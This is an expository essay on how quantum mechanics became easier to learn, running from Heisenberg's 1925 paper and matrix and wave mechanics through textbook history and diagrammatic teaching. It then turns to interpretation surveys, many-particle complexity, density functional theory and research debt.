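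To find a system's amplitudes, Heisenberg kept Newton's equation of motion but replaced the ordinary quantities in it with tables. The old quantum condition still referred to an orbit, so he worked out how it changes from one orbit to the next. He then replaced that change with a difference between the jumps linking a state to higher states and those linking it to lower ones, which left only frequencies and amplitudes. He claimed that his equations determined everything observable about a system. He tried them on a spring whose force is not quite proportional to how far it stretches, and stated the results with almost no working.

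Steven Weinberg, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on particle physics, tried several times to read Heisenberg's paper. He thought he understood quantum mechanics, but he wrote in a 1992 book, "I have never understood Heisenberg's motivations for the mathematical steps in his paper." He called the paper "pure magic". In his terms, great theorists are either sages, whose papers one can usually follow, or magicians, whose papers are often incomprehensible.

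Weinberg was not alone in finding Heisenberg's paper difficult. *What happened on Helgoland 100 years ago—and what didn't?* (Dahn 2025) calls it notoriously obscure and notes that two well-known commentaries on its 15 pages run to 46 and 52 pages. Heisenberg himself was so unsure of the paper that he asked Born to decide whether it was worth submitting.

Aitchison and colleagues think Heisenberg's paper is hard to follow mainly because he left out his calculations. They supply a full set for one of his springs, so a patient reader can now check each line. The set includes what appears to be the first published derivation of several equations that Heisenberg wrote down without explanation, and the answers agree exactly with modern quantum mechanics. No document shows that Heisenberg calculated in this way, and some historians think he guessed the equations by analogy with the classical ones.

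This does not fully answer Weinberg, who asked about Heisenberg's motives. Some of them came from work that his colleagues knew but later readers do not. Heisenberg had just helped the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers with a theory of how atoms scatter light, in which they replaced orbital quantities with quantities that belong to jumps. Heilbron and Rovelli say that much of Heisenberg's procedure would therefore have been familiar to Born. In this respect the paper has become harder to read, because physicists stopped learning the theory it replaced.

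### Matrices and waves

Born soon noticed that Heisenberg's rule was the one mathematicians use to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Hardly any physicist had heard of them in 1925, and Heisenberg had not. With the help of his former student Pascual Jordan, Born put the quantum condition into a single line:

xp − px = iħ

Here x and p are the matrices for position and momentum, and i is the square root of −1. The right-hand side is a matrix with iħ everywhere on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Heisenberg's condition had fixed only the diagonal entries. Born guessed that the others were zero and asked Pauli to help prove it. Pauli refused because he thought Göttingen mathematics would smother Heisenberg's physical ideas, so Jordan found the proof. A student who starts from this equation can derive the condition that Heisenberg reached by a series of intuitive leaps.

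Born, Jordan and Heisenberg completed the theory, now known as matrix mechanics, in November 1925. It was tidy but hard to use. According to Heilbron and Rovelli, Pauli needed weeks of work to calculate hydrogen's energy levels with it, whereas Bohr had found them with a circular orbit and a few lines of algebra.

In January 1926 Schrödinger began to publish another theory, in which a wave ψ describes the electron. For waves that are the same in every direction around a hydrogen nucleus, his equation is

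−(ħ²/2m)(ψ″ + 2ψ′/r) − (e²/r)ψ = Eψ

where r is the distance from the nucleus, ψ′ and ψ″ are the first and second derivatives of ψ, and m and e are the electron's mass and charge, in units that make the electric force e²/r². For electrons bound in the atom, the wave dies away at large distances only for certain values of E, so the whole numbers no longer need a rule of their own.

We can find the lowest energy by trying a wave that fades steadily with distance, ψ = exp(−r/a). Its derivatives are ψ′ = −ψ/a and ψ″ = ψ/a². When we put these into the equation, the terms containing 1/r cancel only if a = ħ²/(me²), about 0.053 nanometres. The remaining terms give E = −ħ²/(2ma²) = −13.6 electronvolts, as Bohr had found. The other energies take more work, but physicists already knew how to solve equations of this kind from their studies of sound and light.

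Planck and Einstein were delighted with Schrödinger's wave mechanics. Einstein had called matrix mechanics "a true witches' multiplication table". Heisenberg thought wave mechanics was horrible, but soon even the matrix physicists used it for calculations.

The new mechanics also gave a good estimate of the energy needed to remove both electrons from a helium atom. If the electrons did not repel each other, this would take 108.8 electronvolts. Including their average repulsion reduces the figure to 74.8, which is about 5% too low and no better than Bohr's. Allowing each electron to partly shield the other from the nucleus gives 77.5, within 2% of the measured value. *Coulomb oscillations as a remedy for the helium atom* (2007) counts these easy calculations among the early triumphs of quantum mechanics. Further work in the old theory had not brought its answer closer to the measured value.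 Heisenberg also calculated helium's energy levels in July 1926, according to a chronology by the Heisenberg-Gesellschaft, a society devoted to his work.

Schrödinger's waves were easier to picture than matrices, but the picture was partly misleading. He took the square of the wave to be the electron's charge, spread out in space. Born argued in June 1926 that the square gives the probability of finding the electron at each place, and most physicists came to agree. For helium, the wave is not in ordinary three-dimensional space, because it depends on six coordinates, three for each electron. Rovelli, a physicist who has his own interpretation of quantum mechanics, thinks the early success of the waves hampered understanding because it drew attention to the wave and away from what people can observe. Not all physicists share his view, but a version of a theory that is easier to calculate with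 can still encourage a wrong idea of what the theory means.

Several physicists, including Schrödinger, argued in 1926 that the two theories were equivalent. Dahn reports that most scholars now consider Schrödinger's proof incomplete and credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the first conclusive one. A 1930 textbook by the physicist Paul Dirac and a 1932 treatise by von Neumann presented quantum mechanics in a common framework. In this framework, the state of a system is a vector, an arrow in an abstract space, and a measurable quantity is an operator, a rule for turning one vector into another.

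We can describe an arrow on a sheet of paper by its coordinates along any two axes. Changing the axes changes the coordinates but not the arrow. Similarly, if a physicist takes the states of definite energy as axes, the operators become Heisenberg's tables. If she uses positions, the coordinates of the state vector become Schrödinger's wave. A student therefore learns one theory instead of the two that physicists faced in 1926, and can use whichever form makes a problem easier. But, as with Wigner's use of symmetry, she first needs more mathematics, in this case linear algebra, the study of vectors and matrices.

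### The same oscillator by two routes

The harmonic oscillator, a weight on a perfect spring, lets us compare Heisenberg's reasoning directly with a textbook's. Its energy is

H = p²/2m + ½mω²x²

For ordinary numbers, a sum of two squares u² + v² equals (u − iv)(u + iv). Textbooks that follow Dirac's approach try the same trick here and define two operators:

a = √(mω/2ħ) · (x + ip/mω)
a† = √(mω/2ħ) · (x − ip/mω)

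Multiplying them gives H/ħω plus an extra term, because xp and px differ. By Born's rule the extra term is −½ for a†a and +½ for aa†. Therefore

H = ħω(a†a + ½) and aa† − a†a = 1

From these two equations it follows that Ha = aH − ħωa. Applied to a state with energy E, this means that a produces a state with energy E − ħω, one step lower. In the same way, a† produces a state one step higher, so physicists call the two ladder operators. The energy is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the ladder must have a bottom rung, where a gives zero. There a†a is also zero, which leaves an energy of ½ħω. Climbing n steps gives

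E = (n + ½)ħω

The old quantum theory gave the right spacing between the energy levels of a harmonic oscillator but put the lowest level at zero. In a carbon monoxide molecule, whose two atoms vibrate almost as if a spring joined them, the two lowest levels are about 0.27 electronvolts apart. The gas therefore absorbs infrared light with a wavelength of about 4.7 micrometres.

Heisenberg reached the same formula as a by-product of his irregular spring. Aitchison and colleagues show how his method works when we apply it directly to the perfect one. The equation of motion requires every jump that occurs to have frequency ω. If we assume that jumps occur only between neighbouring states, the quantum condition becomes

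X(n+1, n)² − X(n, n−1)² = ħ/(2mω)

The squares therefore rise by the same amount at each step. The lowest state has nothing below it to jump to, so the series starts from zero and X(n, n−1)² = nħ/(2mω). The first entries of Heisenberg's table, in units of √(ħ/2mω), are

| Jump from state | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | √1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | √1 | 0 | √2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | √2 | 0 | √3 |
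| 3 | 0 | 0 | √3 | 0 |

His multiplication rule now gives the energy. For state 1, the entry for x² is √1 × √1 + √2 × √2 = 3 units of ħ/(2mω). The energy stored in the spring is ½mω² times this entry, or ¾ħω. The moving weight has the same amount of energy, so the total is 1½ħω, matching the formula for n = 1.

Heisenberg's route is about as short as the textbook's, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend it for undergraduates. For the oscillator, then, much of the difficulty lay in his exposition, because he placed an easy example inside a harder one and left out the steps. But ladder operators improve on his method. He had to assume that only transitions between neighbouring states matter, and Born and Jordan removed that assumption with a rather involved argument. With ladder operators, the argument takes one line. The position x is proportional to a + a†, which moves a state one rung down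 or up, so all other entries in the table must be zero.

A student who has seen the ladder of energy levels can also tell without calculating that a stiffer spring has more widely spaced levels and a higher lowest energy. By de Regt's test, the theory of the oscillator is intelligible to her, even if she has no picture of what the weight is doing.

### What textbooks left out

Quantum mechanics spread quickly through the curriculum. In the early 1940s many American physicists still earned doctorates without taking a course in it, but by 1961 Richard Feynman was teaching it to first-year undergraduates at Caltech. He later admitted that some of his material was too advanced for them.

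In *Quantum Legacies*, the historian Kaiser (2020) examined how the teaching of quantum mechanics changed in between. In the 1930s, American teachers spent time on what the theory meant. Robert Oppenheimer gave nearly 20% of his Berkeley lecture notes to interpretation, and examiners at Caltech asked doctoral students about the physical meaning of ψ and the nature of observation. By 1953, a Caltech student complained that his work on paradoxes had been "of no use in the exam", which had consisted of standard calculations.

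Kaiser links the change to class size. Oppenheimer had lectured to about two dozen students. After the Second World War, graduate courses in quantum mechanics typically had 40 to 60 students, and those at Berkeley and MIT had over 100. Kaiser compared lecture notes from departments that had grown with notes from departments that had not. Where classes were three times as large, the share of time teachers spent on conceptual puzzles was only one-fifth as large. Lothar Nordheim, with a dozen students at Duke in 1950, spent two lectures on an experiment that shows particles behaving like waves. Freeman Dyson, whose class at Cornell was nearly three times as large, told his students he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

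Textbooks changed too. Leonard Schiff's *Quantum Mechanics* (1949) introduces Schrödinger's equation on page 21, while David Bohm's *Quantum Theory* (1951) introduces it on page 191, after several chapters on the theory's meaning. Reviewers praised both, but Schiff's became the standard text, helped by homework problems that suited large classes. The two books' success is hard to compare fairly because Bohm lost his post at Princeton after refusing to name names to a congressional committee, and he left the country within months of publication.

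Kaiser's count of homework problems is stronger evidence. He and his assistants copied every problem from 33 American textbooks for first-year graduate students, published between 1949 and 1979. Only about 10% of the 6,261 problems required students to discuss anything in words. When enrolments fell steeply around 1970, questions about meaning returned. More than half the problems in one 1976 textbook required a written explanation, and Stanford nearly doubled the share of such questions in its doctoral exam.

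A general change of taste among physicists would not easily explain why discussion recovered, though it could have caused the decline. Other countries also fit Kaiser's account. British and Soviet textbooks had few discussion questions while enrolments were high. France, West Germany and Austria had no comparable boom, and textbooks there continued to include long chapters on interpretation. The evidence is only correlational, and Kaiser had to estimate some class sizes from the number of doctorates awarded a few years later.

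Kaiser insists that the postwar courses were "anything but" a dumbing down. Later editions of Schiff's book gave beginners problems that would have defeated leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier. Students learned to calculate far more but spent less time on what the calculations meant. The optimists' history of ever easier textbooks therefore needs qualifying, because although some of the ease came from better mathematics, some came from no longer asking students the questions that had troubled the founders, including the measurement problem, the question of how a range of possible results becomes a single one.

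### Teaching school pupils with diagrams

Von Neumann disowned his mathematical framework for quantum mechanics three years after publishing his treatise, and spent much of his later career looking for a better one. Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues mention this in *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* (2025) to support their alternative, Quantum Picturalism, which replaces the algebra with diagrams.

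Lines in the diagrams stand for qubits, the quantum counterparts of a computer's bits. Coloured dots with several legs, called spiders, stand for operations on the qubits. Two connected spiders of the same colour fuse into one. If two spiders of different colours share two legs, one can cut both legs. A spider with only two legs is just a line.

These rules are enough to show, for example, that a second CNOT gate, a common operation on two qubits, undoes the first. The gate is drawn as a spider of one colour on the first line, joined by a leg to a spider of another colour on the second. When one gate follows another, the spiders on each line fuse, leaving two spiders of different colours that share two legs. Cutting those legs leaves two plain lines, so the qubits come out as they went in. To show this with algebra, a student would multiply two matrices with 16 entries each, or 64 each for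 three qubits.

Mathematicians have proved that any equation about qubits that follows from the usual rules also follows from the diagrams, so the diagrams can fully replace the algebra in this part of the theory. A beginner using them only needs to know how to add angles. The algebra uses matrices, which most pupils in England never study because they are part of an advanced mathematics course that only 4.7% of A-level students in state schools took in 2021.

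*Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the method on British pupils aged 16 to 18 in the summer of 2023. Each week for eight weeks, the pupils watched a recorded lecture and attended an hour-long online tutorial. They then had three weeks to complete an exam at home. Except for two simple ones, the questions came from past Oxford postgraduate exams, with small changes to fit the pupils' notation. For one question, they had to show that a three-qubit circuit has no overall effect.

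Both reports give a headline pass rate of 82%, with 48% earning a distinction. These percentages exclude pupils who failed two simple questions, which the researchers had included to detect anyone who had barely read the material. Among all 54 pupils, the average mark was 57.9 out of 100. Thirty-six (67%) reached the pass mark of 50, and 20 of them (37% of all pupils) earned a distinction. The true pass rate may be lower than 67%, because under the exam's rules nobody who failed the simple questions could pass. The marks are still impressive, as nearly four in five pupils had known little or nothing about quantum theory, and about two-thirds studied for only one or two hours a week.

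However, the pupils were not typical, because they came from 734 volunteers who were willing to take an extra course during their own exam season. Coecke and colleagues say the pupils were chosen at random, but Dündar-Coecke and colleagues describe a purposive sample, which normally means that researchers select people for particular characteristics. The researchers report marks for only 54 of the 75 pupils they recruited, which would make the course look more effective than it was if the missing pupils were weaker.

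The marking was not independent either. Bob Coecke and Aleks Kissinger, who wrote a textbook on the method, marked the exam without seeing each other's marks, and Coecke's were significantly higher. A third author of the study settled the larger disagreements. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that employs Coecke and several other authors, paid for the study.

The experiment also can't show that diagrams work better than algebra, because no comparison group learned the same material the usual way. *Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021) refers to an earlier prediction that pupils using diagrams could outperform teachers using algebra, and describes plans to give the tasks to postgraduates and art students as well, but the 2025 reports contain no such comparison. The researchers also didn't test the pupils before the course or check months later what they remembered.

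Finally, the course covers only part of quantum mechanics. It treats time in separate steps and leaves out Schrödinger's equation, so a pupil with a distinction would not have learned how to find the energies of a hydrogen atom or a vibrating molecule. This may not matter much for designing quantum computers, since researchers in the field use the same diagrams. But Dündar-Coecke and colleagues quote a pupil who thought the course "could have covered more understanding of how the system connects to physics".

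## What remains hard in quantum physics

A century of rewriting has made quantum mechanics teachable, but physicists still disagree about what the theory implies about the world, and they often can't work out what it predicts for more than a few particles. The disagreement arises even for a single particle, where the calculations are easy, and resolving it would not make the harder calculations feasible.

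### The measurement problem

According to most textbooks, a system's state changes smoothly, following Schrödinger's equation, until somebody measures it. Then it jumps to a state that matches the result. The measurement problem is that the equation alone never produces this jump. Suppose a particle has two possible states, 0 and 1, and a detector shows "0" for one and "1" for the other. A physicist can also prepare the particle in a superposition, a combination such as

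0.6 × (state 0) + 0.8 × (state 1)

Schrödinger's equation is linear, which means that a combination of two starting states turns into the same combination of their outcomes. If we apply the equation to the detector as well, the measurement ends in

0.6 × (particle in 0, detector shows "0") + 0.8 × (particle in 1, detector shows "1")

The detector shows "0" in 0.6² = 36% of runs and "1" in the other 64%. We can't tell from the final state which result occurred in a particular run. Including the experimenter's eyes and brain in the calculation only adds them to both parts of the combination. Air molecules and light that bounce off the detector soon make interference between the two parts practically undetectable. This process is called decoherence, and it leaves both parts in the state.

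Crowther (2025), in *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?*, follows the philosopher Tim Maudlin in presenting the problem as a conflict between three claims. They are that the wave function (Schrödinger's ψ) describes a system completely, that it always obeys a linear equation, and that every measurement has one definite result. Three well-known proposals each give up one of these claims:

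- Bohmian mechanics adds particles that always have definite positions and are guided by the wave. It reproduces the standard predictions but is hard to reconcile with relativity.
- Collapse theories change Schrödinger's equation so that the wave function sometimes collapses by itself. This is rare for one particle and almost immediate for a large object. These theories make slightly different predictions, which no experiment has yet confirmed.
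- The many-worlds interpretation says that every result happens, each in its own branch of reality. Its defenders then have to explain why one result is more likely than another.

Another response is to deny that the wave function describes physical reality. If it only summarises what somebody knows or expects, its collapse is no more mysterious than a change of mind. Some versions of the Copenhagen interpretation, which descends from Bohr and Heisenberg, take this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* notes, however, that different authors mean different things by "Copenhagen". The drawback of this view is that it leaves physicists with less to say, or nothing, about what happens when nobody is measuring.

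Physicists disagree about whether there is a problem. In *Three questions on the future of quantum science and technology* (2026), Pearle recalls seeing it in his first undergraduate course on quantum physics, while Vlatko Vedral says it disappears once we treat everything, including the apparatus, quantum mechanically. But the calculation above treated the detector this way and ended with both results, so Vedral's answer will satisfy only someone willing to accept both.

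### What Feynman meant

Pessimists often quote Richard Feynman's remark that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". It comes from one of his 1964 Messenger Lectures, whose text is in Information Philosopher's *Probability and Uncertainty*. Feynman was contrasting quantum mechanics with relativity. He doubted an old newspaper claim that only twelve people understood relativity, because many people understood the theory in some way after reading Einstein's paper.

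Earlier in the same lecture, however, he had said that physicists had known how electrons and light behave since they found the correct equations in 1925 and 1926. He called the remaining difficulty "psychological" and said it came from asking "But how can it be like that?", which he attributed to a vain desire to see the behaviour in terms of something familiar. He advised his listeners to stop asking and enjoy the description.

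Feynman was therefore talking mainly about imaginative understanding, and he thought physicists already had an accurate description. He added that nobody knows how nature can be like that, which suggests that an explanation is missing as well as a mental picture. He regarded the search for an explanation as a blind alley, but people who work on interpretations think it is worthwhile.

### What physicists believe now

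For the theory's centenary in 2025, the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on quantum mechanics, and also invited people at an anniversary meeting on Heligoland. Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, reports the answers of the 1,101 who responded. Asked for the best interpretation, they chose:

| Interpretation | Share |
|---|---|
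| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic (the quantum state represents information) | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics (states describe relations between systems) | 4% |
| Another interpretation | 11% |
| None, or unknown | 4% |
| No interpretation needed | 2% |

Only 24% were confident that the interpretation they chose was correct. The others called it adequate, or just the best they knew of, or just a useful tool. People who chose the same interpretation also disagreed about what it says. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 29% thought the wave function represents something real and 63% thought it represents only information. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Gibney's article, includes a question about whether an unobserved electron sent toward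 a screen with two slits goes through both. Of the respondents, 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% said the question was meaningless.

At most about 7% of the people *Nature* invited took part, and those with no interest in interpretation probably ignored the email. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) makes a similar point about physicists who simply calculate. The percentages may therefore be quite inaccurate for physicists as a whole, but other polls have also found disagreement. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open online poll of 1,675 people, mostly reached through the American Physical Society. Copenhagen received 35.7%. Many worlds received 11%, less than either "other" or "no opinion".

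Physicists also show little sign of converging on one interpretation. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) cites a 2016 poll of 149 physicists by S. Sivasundaram and K. H. Nielsen, in which 39% favored Copenhagen and 36% had no preference. In *Nature*'s survey, opinions varied at every career stage, according to CERN Courier. If physicists were slowly getting used to one picture of the quantum world, as people got used to a moving Earth, we would expect younger physicists to agree more than older ones.

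### Is this a limit of the human mind?

In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan argues that physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it works, even though it does not make sense to most of them. He takes this as a sign that physics is running into the limits of a brain that evolved for reproduction, and predicts that further progress will leave people more confused. Deutsch says that the many-worlds interpretation makes perfect sense of the theory. Horgan replies that hardly any other physicists find it compelling, and doubts that something counts as an explanation if it persuades almost nobody else.

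The polls do not support that reply, since a minority of 11% to 15% is not negligible. They do support Horgan's claim that physicists rely on the theory without agreeing on what it means. The physicist Renato Renner, quoted by Gibney, was surprised by the inconsistent answers, which suggest that many researchers use the theory without thinking deeply about its meaning. This could also reflect physicists' training, since textbooks largely neglected interpretation for decades.

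The interpretations all share what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "common operational core", the rules for calculating the probabilities of experimental results. A Bohmian and a believer in many worlds predict the same spectrum for hydrogen, and each can follow the other's account well enough to criticise it. Physicists have several pictures of what might be going on but lack the evidence to choose between them. A much cleverer species with the same experiments might be in the same position. An obstacle that any observer would face isn't cognitive closure by Vlerick and Boudry's standard.

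The cleverer species might instead think of a better interpretation, which would support Horgan. Nobody can rule this out, but a century without agreement is weak evidence for it. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, Hossenfelder (2010) cites the interpretation of quantum mechanics as an example of a question on which long efforts have brought no progress, but she argues that we can't infer a fundamental limit from this because the necessary data or ideas may not have arrived yet. Experiments may eventually test collapse theories, and 58% of *Nature*'s respondents expected experiments to help decide between interpretations.

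A deeper theory might also settle the matter. Crowther asks why physicists expect a future theory of quantum gravity to explain general relativity but seldom expect it to explain quantum mechanics. Three-quarters of respondents to *Nature*'s survey thought a more complete theory would eventually replace quantum mechanics. Such a theory could explain why the present rules work, but physicists might disagree just as much about what it means.

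How serious the disagreement seems also depends on what one wants from a theory. The physicist Sean Carroll considers relativity easier to understand than quantum mechanics because it only rearranges familiar ideas of space and time. Orzel (2011), in *Quantum Mechanics vs. Relativity*, agrees that relativity is philosophically easier but says that its mathematics is harder. General relativity rests on a simple idea, but calculating with it is very difficult. Orzel, an experimental physicist, admits that he could not explain how to calculate the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, though he had read about it in a textbook three days before. By contrast, every physics student learns to calculate something with quantum mechanics, while many never take a course in general relativity. If understanding a theory means being able to use it, physicists understand quantum mechanics better than general relativity.

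### Why many particles are harder than one

Orzel's comparison holds for the problems students meet, which usually involve one or two particles. With more particles, an exact description soon requires an unmanageable amount of information.

A particle with two states, up and down, needs two amplitudes. Two such particles have four joint states (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and each needs its own amplitude. Every further particle doubles the number, so n particles need 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 30 particles this is about a billion, which a good laptop can store. For 50 it is about 10¹⁵, and for 300 it is

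2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write this list down even with one number on every atom.

If the particles were independent, 600 numbers would be enough, two for each. The rest are necessary because particles that interact usually become entangled. Tossing 300 coins also has 2³⁰⁰ possible outcomes, but a computer can simulate the tosses at random, one at a time, without storing a list of the outcomes. This approach often fails for quantum particles because amplitudes can be negative and cancel each other. The quantity a physicist wants may be the small amount left after many large contributions cancel, and random sampling then needs an impractical number of tries to estimate it.

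### Replacing the wave function with a density

Chemists nevertheless calculate the properties of molecules with dozens or hundreds of electrons every day. In the 1960s, the physicist Walter Kohn found the most widely used way around the problem, which he later called an "exponential wall" in his *Nobel Lecture*. His method, density functional theory, replaces the wave function with the electron density, which gives only the average number of electrons at each place.

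Benzene, a ring of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, has 42 electrons. Its wave function depends on three coordinates for each electron, or 126 coordinates. Storing it on a crude grid with ten points in each direction would take 10¹²⁶ numbers. The electron density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are, so storing it on the same grid would take 1,000 numbers.

The density might seem to leave out nearly everything, but in 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Kohn proved that, for a molecule in its lowest state, it determines the rest. Their proof is short. Suppose two different arrangements of nuclei gave the same density, and let E₁ and E₂ be the lowest energies of the electrons in each. If we put the second wave function into the first arrangement, the electrons' energy changes only because the nuclei attract them differently. This change, D, depends only on the density.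 The second wave function is not the best one for the first arrangement, so the energy it gives must be above the minimum:

E₁ < E₂ + D

Swapping the two arrangements gives E₂ < E₁ − D. Adding the two inequalities gives E₁ + E₂ < E₁ + E₂, which is impossible. Each density therefore belongs to only one arrangement of nuclei, and that arrangement determines Schrödinger's equation and everything that follows from it.

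This shows that a formula for the energy in terms of the density exists, but not what it is. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham made the idea practical by imagining electrons that do not repel each other but have the same density as the real ones. A computer starts with an estimated density, calculates the average force on each imaginary electron, solves an equation for one electron at a time, and adds up the results to get a new density. It repeats these steps until the density stops changing. Everything the average force leaves out goes into a correction term, which physicists have to approximate. One simple approximation treats each small region as if it were part of a uniform gas of electrons.

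Doubling the number of electrons makes the calculation take roughly eight times as long in standard versions of the method, whereas doubling the number of particles in an exact description squares the length of the list. Kohn shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and UC Santa Barbara's *Walter Kohn* calls his theory an essential tool for studying electronic materials.

A chemist can calculate benzene's energy correctly and still not know why the molecule is so stable. She explains its stability with the higher-level concept that six of the electrons are shared around the whole ring. She can then expect, without calculation, that other flat rings with six shared electrons will also be unusually stable. This meets de Regt's test of intelligibility, though she may not know what most of the wave function looks like.

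### Anderson's "More Is Different"

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson argued that such concepts are more than a convenience. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them. He thought that new properties appear at each level of size and complexity, and that scientists need new ideas to understand them.

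One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The molecule turns inside out tens of billions of times a second. Its lowest state is an equal combination of both forms, as the symmetry of the laws would lead a physicist to expect. Heavier molecules of this kind flip more slowly. A sugar molecule from a plant practically never changes into its mirror image, although the relevant laws treat both forms alike. Someone reasoning only from the symmetry would not expect to find one form and hardly any of the other. To explain the sugar, a scientist also has to know that living things make only one form.

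Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold metals, illustrates the same point. Experimenters discovered it in 1911, and physicists had the equation that governs the electrons by 1926, but they explained the effect only in 1957, when they realised that the electrons form pairs. Nobody had predicted it from the equation, and without the experiments perhaps nobody would have thought to look for it.

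Anderson's argument counts against the idea that a theory of everything would let people understand everything. It gives less support to pessimism about what the human mind can understand, because the new concepts are often simple. Paired electrons, for example, are much easier to think about than 10⁹⁰ amplitudes. But people have to discover these concepts one by one, and each adds to what a student must learn.

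Hossenfelder mentions a stronger result by Gu and colleagues, who showed that some large-scale properties of a particular infinite model cannot be derived from its basic rules, even in theory. The result doesn't apply directly to real materials, which are finite, but a large finite system might still be intractable in practice.

### Where nobody knows a shortcut

Density functional theory is least reliable when electrons strongly influence each other's movements. Its simplest approximations predict that lanthanum copper oxide conducts electricity like a metal, but the material is an insulator. Replacing some of the lanthanum with other elements turns it into a superconductor at unusually high temperatures. Experimenters discovered this family of superconductors in 1986, and physicists still do not agree on how they work.

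Many of them study the Hubbard model, a much simplified version of such a material. Electrons hop between neighbouring sites on a grid, and each pair sharing a site adds a fixed amount of energy. These rules are simple, but each site can be empty, hold one electron with either of two spins, or hold one of each, so a grid of 10 by 10 sites has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible arrangements. Physicists have an exact solution for a single row of sites but not for a flat grid, and good approximate methods have sometimes disagreed about what the electrons do.

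There may be no general shortcut. Computer scientists have shown that calculating the lowest energy of an arbitrary set of interacting two-state particles is so hard that they do not expect even quantum computers to do it efficiently in every case. Real materials may be easier than the worst cases. A quantum computer with 300 reliable qubits could hold a state that no ordinary computer can store, but each run would give its users only 300 zeros and ones. They might learn how a material behaves and still lack a concept, like the electron pairs, that explains why.

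Hossenfelder argues that we can never be certain that something is impossible in practice, because any such argument rests on a theory that could be wrong. That is true, but it is little help to someone who needs an answer about a particular material. The list of 2³⁰⁰ numbers will stay out of reach unless quantum mechanics is wrong, so progress depends on finding questions that can be answered without the list.

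### What each difficulty supports

The dispute over interpretation gives some support to the claim that people will calculate with accurate theories without grasping them intuitively, but the support is strong only if grasping a theory requires an agreed picture of what happens between measurements. The dispute also bears on whether parts of the world will never be described accurately. If one interpretation is true and no experiment can single it out, people may already have the right description without ever knowing that it is right. The cause would then be missing evidence rather than the limits of the human mind.

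The difficulty with many particles supports the claim that people will know a theory's postulates but be unable to derive their consequences in cases that matter. For exact descriptions of large entangled systems, this limit is about as firm as any, and it would also apply to aliens with ordinary computers. For the questions scientists usually ask, the limit is soft, and they have repeatedly moved it with better approximations and new concepts. Neither difficulty supports the claim that the postulates are too intricate to learn, since students learn those of quantum mechanics every year.

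## How theories are made simpler, and whether the next ones will be

Thermodynamics and quantum mechanics became easier to learn because people changed them in particular ways. Whether future theories will also become easier depends on whether such changes would work on them and whether anyone has enough reason to make them.

### What people changed

The two histories contain at least six kinds of change, and each had a drawback.

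| Change | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Better notation | Clapeyron drew Carnot's engine cycle as a loop on a graph | The graph also made a false theory of heat look tidier |
| A concept that replaces many rules | Gibbs derived the conditions for equilibrium from the principle that entropy reaches a maximum | Entropy is hard to picture |
| Removal of a false assumption | Clausius gave up the idea that an engine uses up no heat | Bodies no longer contain a definite amount of heat |
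| A new order of presentation | Textbooks begin with the rule for xp − px, which Born found by studying Heisenberg's tables | Students don't see what led anyone to the rule |
| Omission | Crowded American courses dropped most discussion of what ψ means | Students spend less time on what their results mean |
| Earlier teaching of mathematics | Students meet matrices before quantum mechanics, though hardly any physicist knew them in 1925 | The preparation takes longer |

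Textbooks can therefore get easier for different reasons. Training time is T = s · K / r, where a newcomer learns a share s of a field's knowledge K at a rate r. A new concept or the removal of a false assumption reduces K, because students no longer need the rules and corrections that went with the old version. Better notation and a better order of topics raise r. Leaving material out lowers s, which saves time even if nobody understands the theory any better. Teaching the mathematics earlier only moves the work to an earlier course, unless several subjects use that mathematics, as with linear algebra.

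Notation can matter a great deal, though it may seem the most superficial item in the table. Orzel (2014), in *Ten Inessential Papers in Quantum Physics*, argues that the first paper on an idea is rarely the best explanation of it. He has heard that physics advanced faster in mainland Europe than in England during the 1700s because physicists there used Leibniz's notation for calculus instead of Newton's, but this is hard to test. His firmer example is James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, which are very hard to follow in their original form. There were twenty of them in 1865, and Oliver Heaviside and others later used vectors to condense them into the four that students now learn.

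Wood (2025), in *Simplifying Academic Knowledge*, groups simplifications into redesigned concepts, new jargon or symbols, and "black boxes", which hide part of the working from the user. He counts something as a simplification only if it is at least as powerful as the original, so a popular book on quantum mechanics doesn't qualify, because its readers can't make detailed predictions. By this standard, a course that leaves out the meaning of ψ is a simplification for someone who wants to calculate spectra, but not for someone who wants to know what the theory implies about the world.

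### Research debt

Distillation means rewriting a result so that it takes less effort to learn, without changing its content. In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah and Shan Carter compare undistilled research to the debt a programmer takes on by writing messy code, which saves time at first but slows down everyone who later has to change it. Researchers who publish an idea before they have fully worked it out leave the rest of the work to their readers. Olah and Carter say that people treat the long effort to reach the edge of a field as a rite of passage, but that much of this effort is needed only because of poor explanations.

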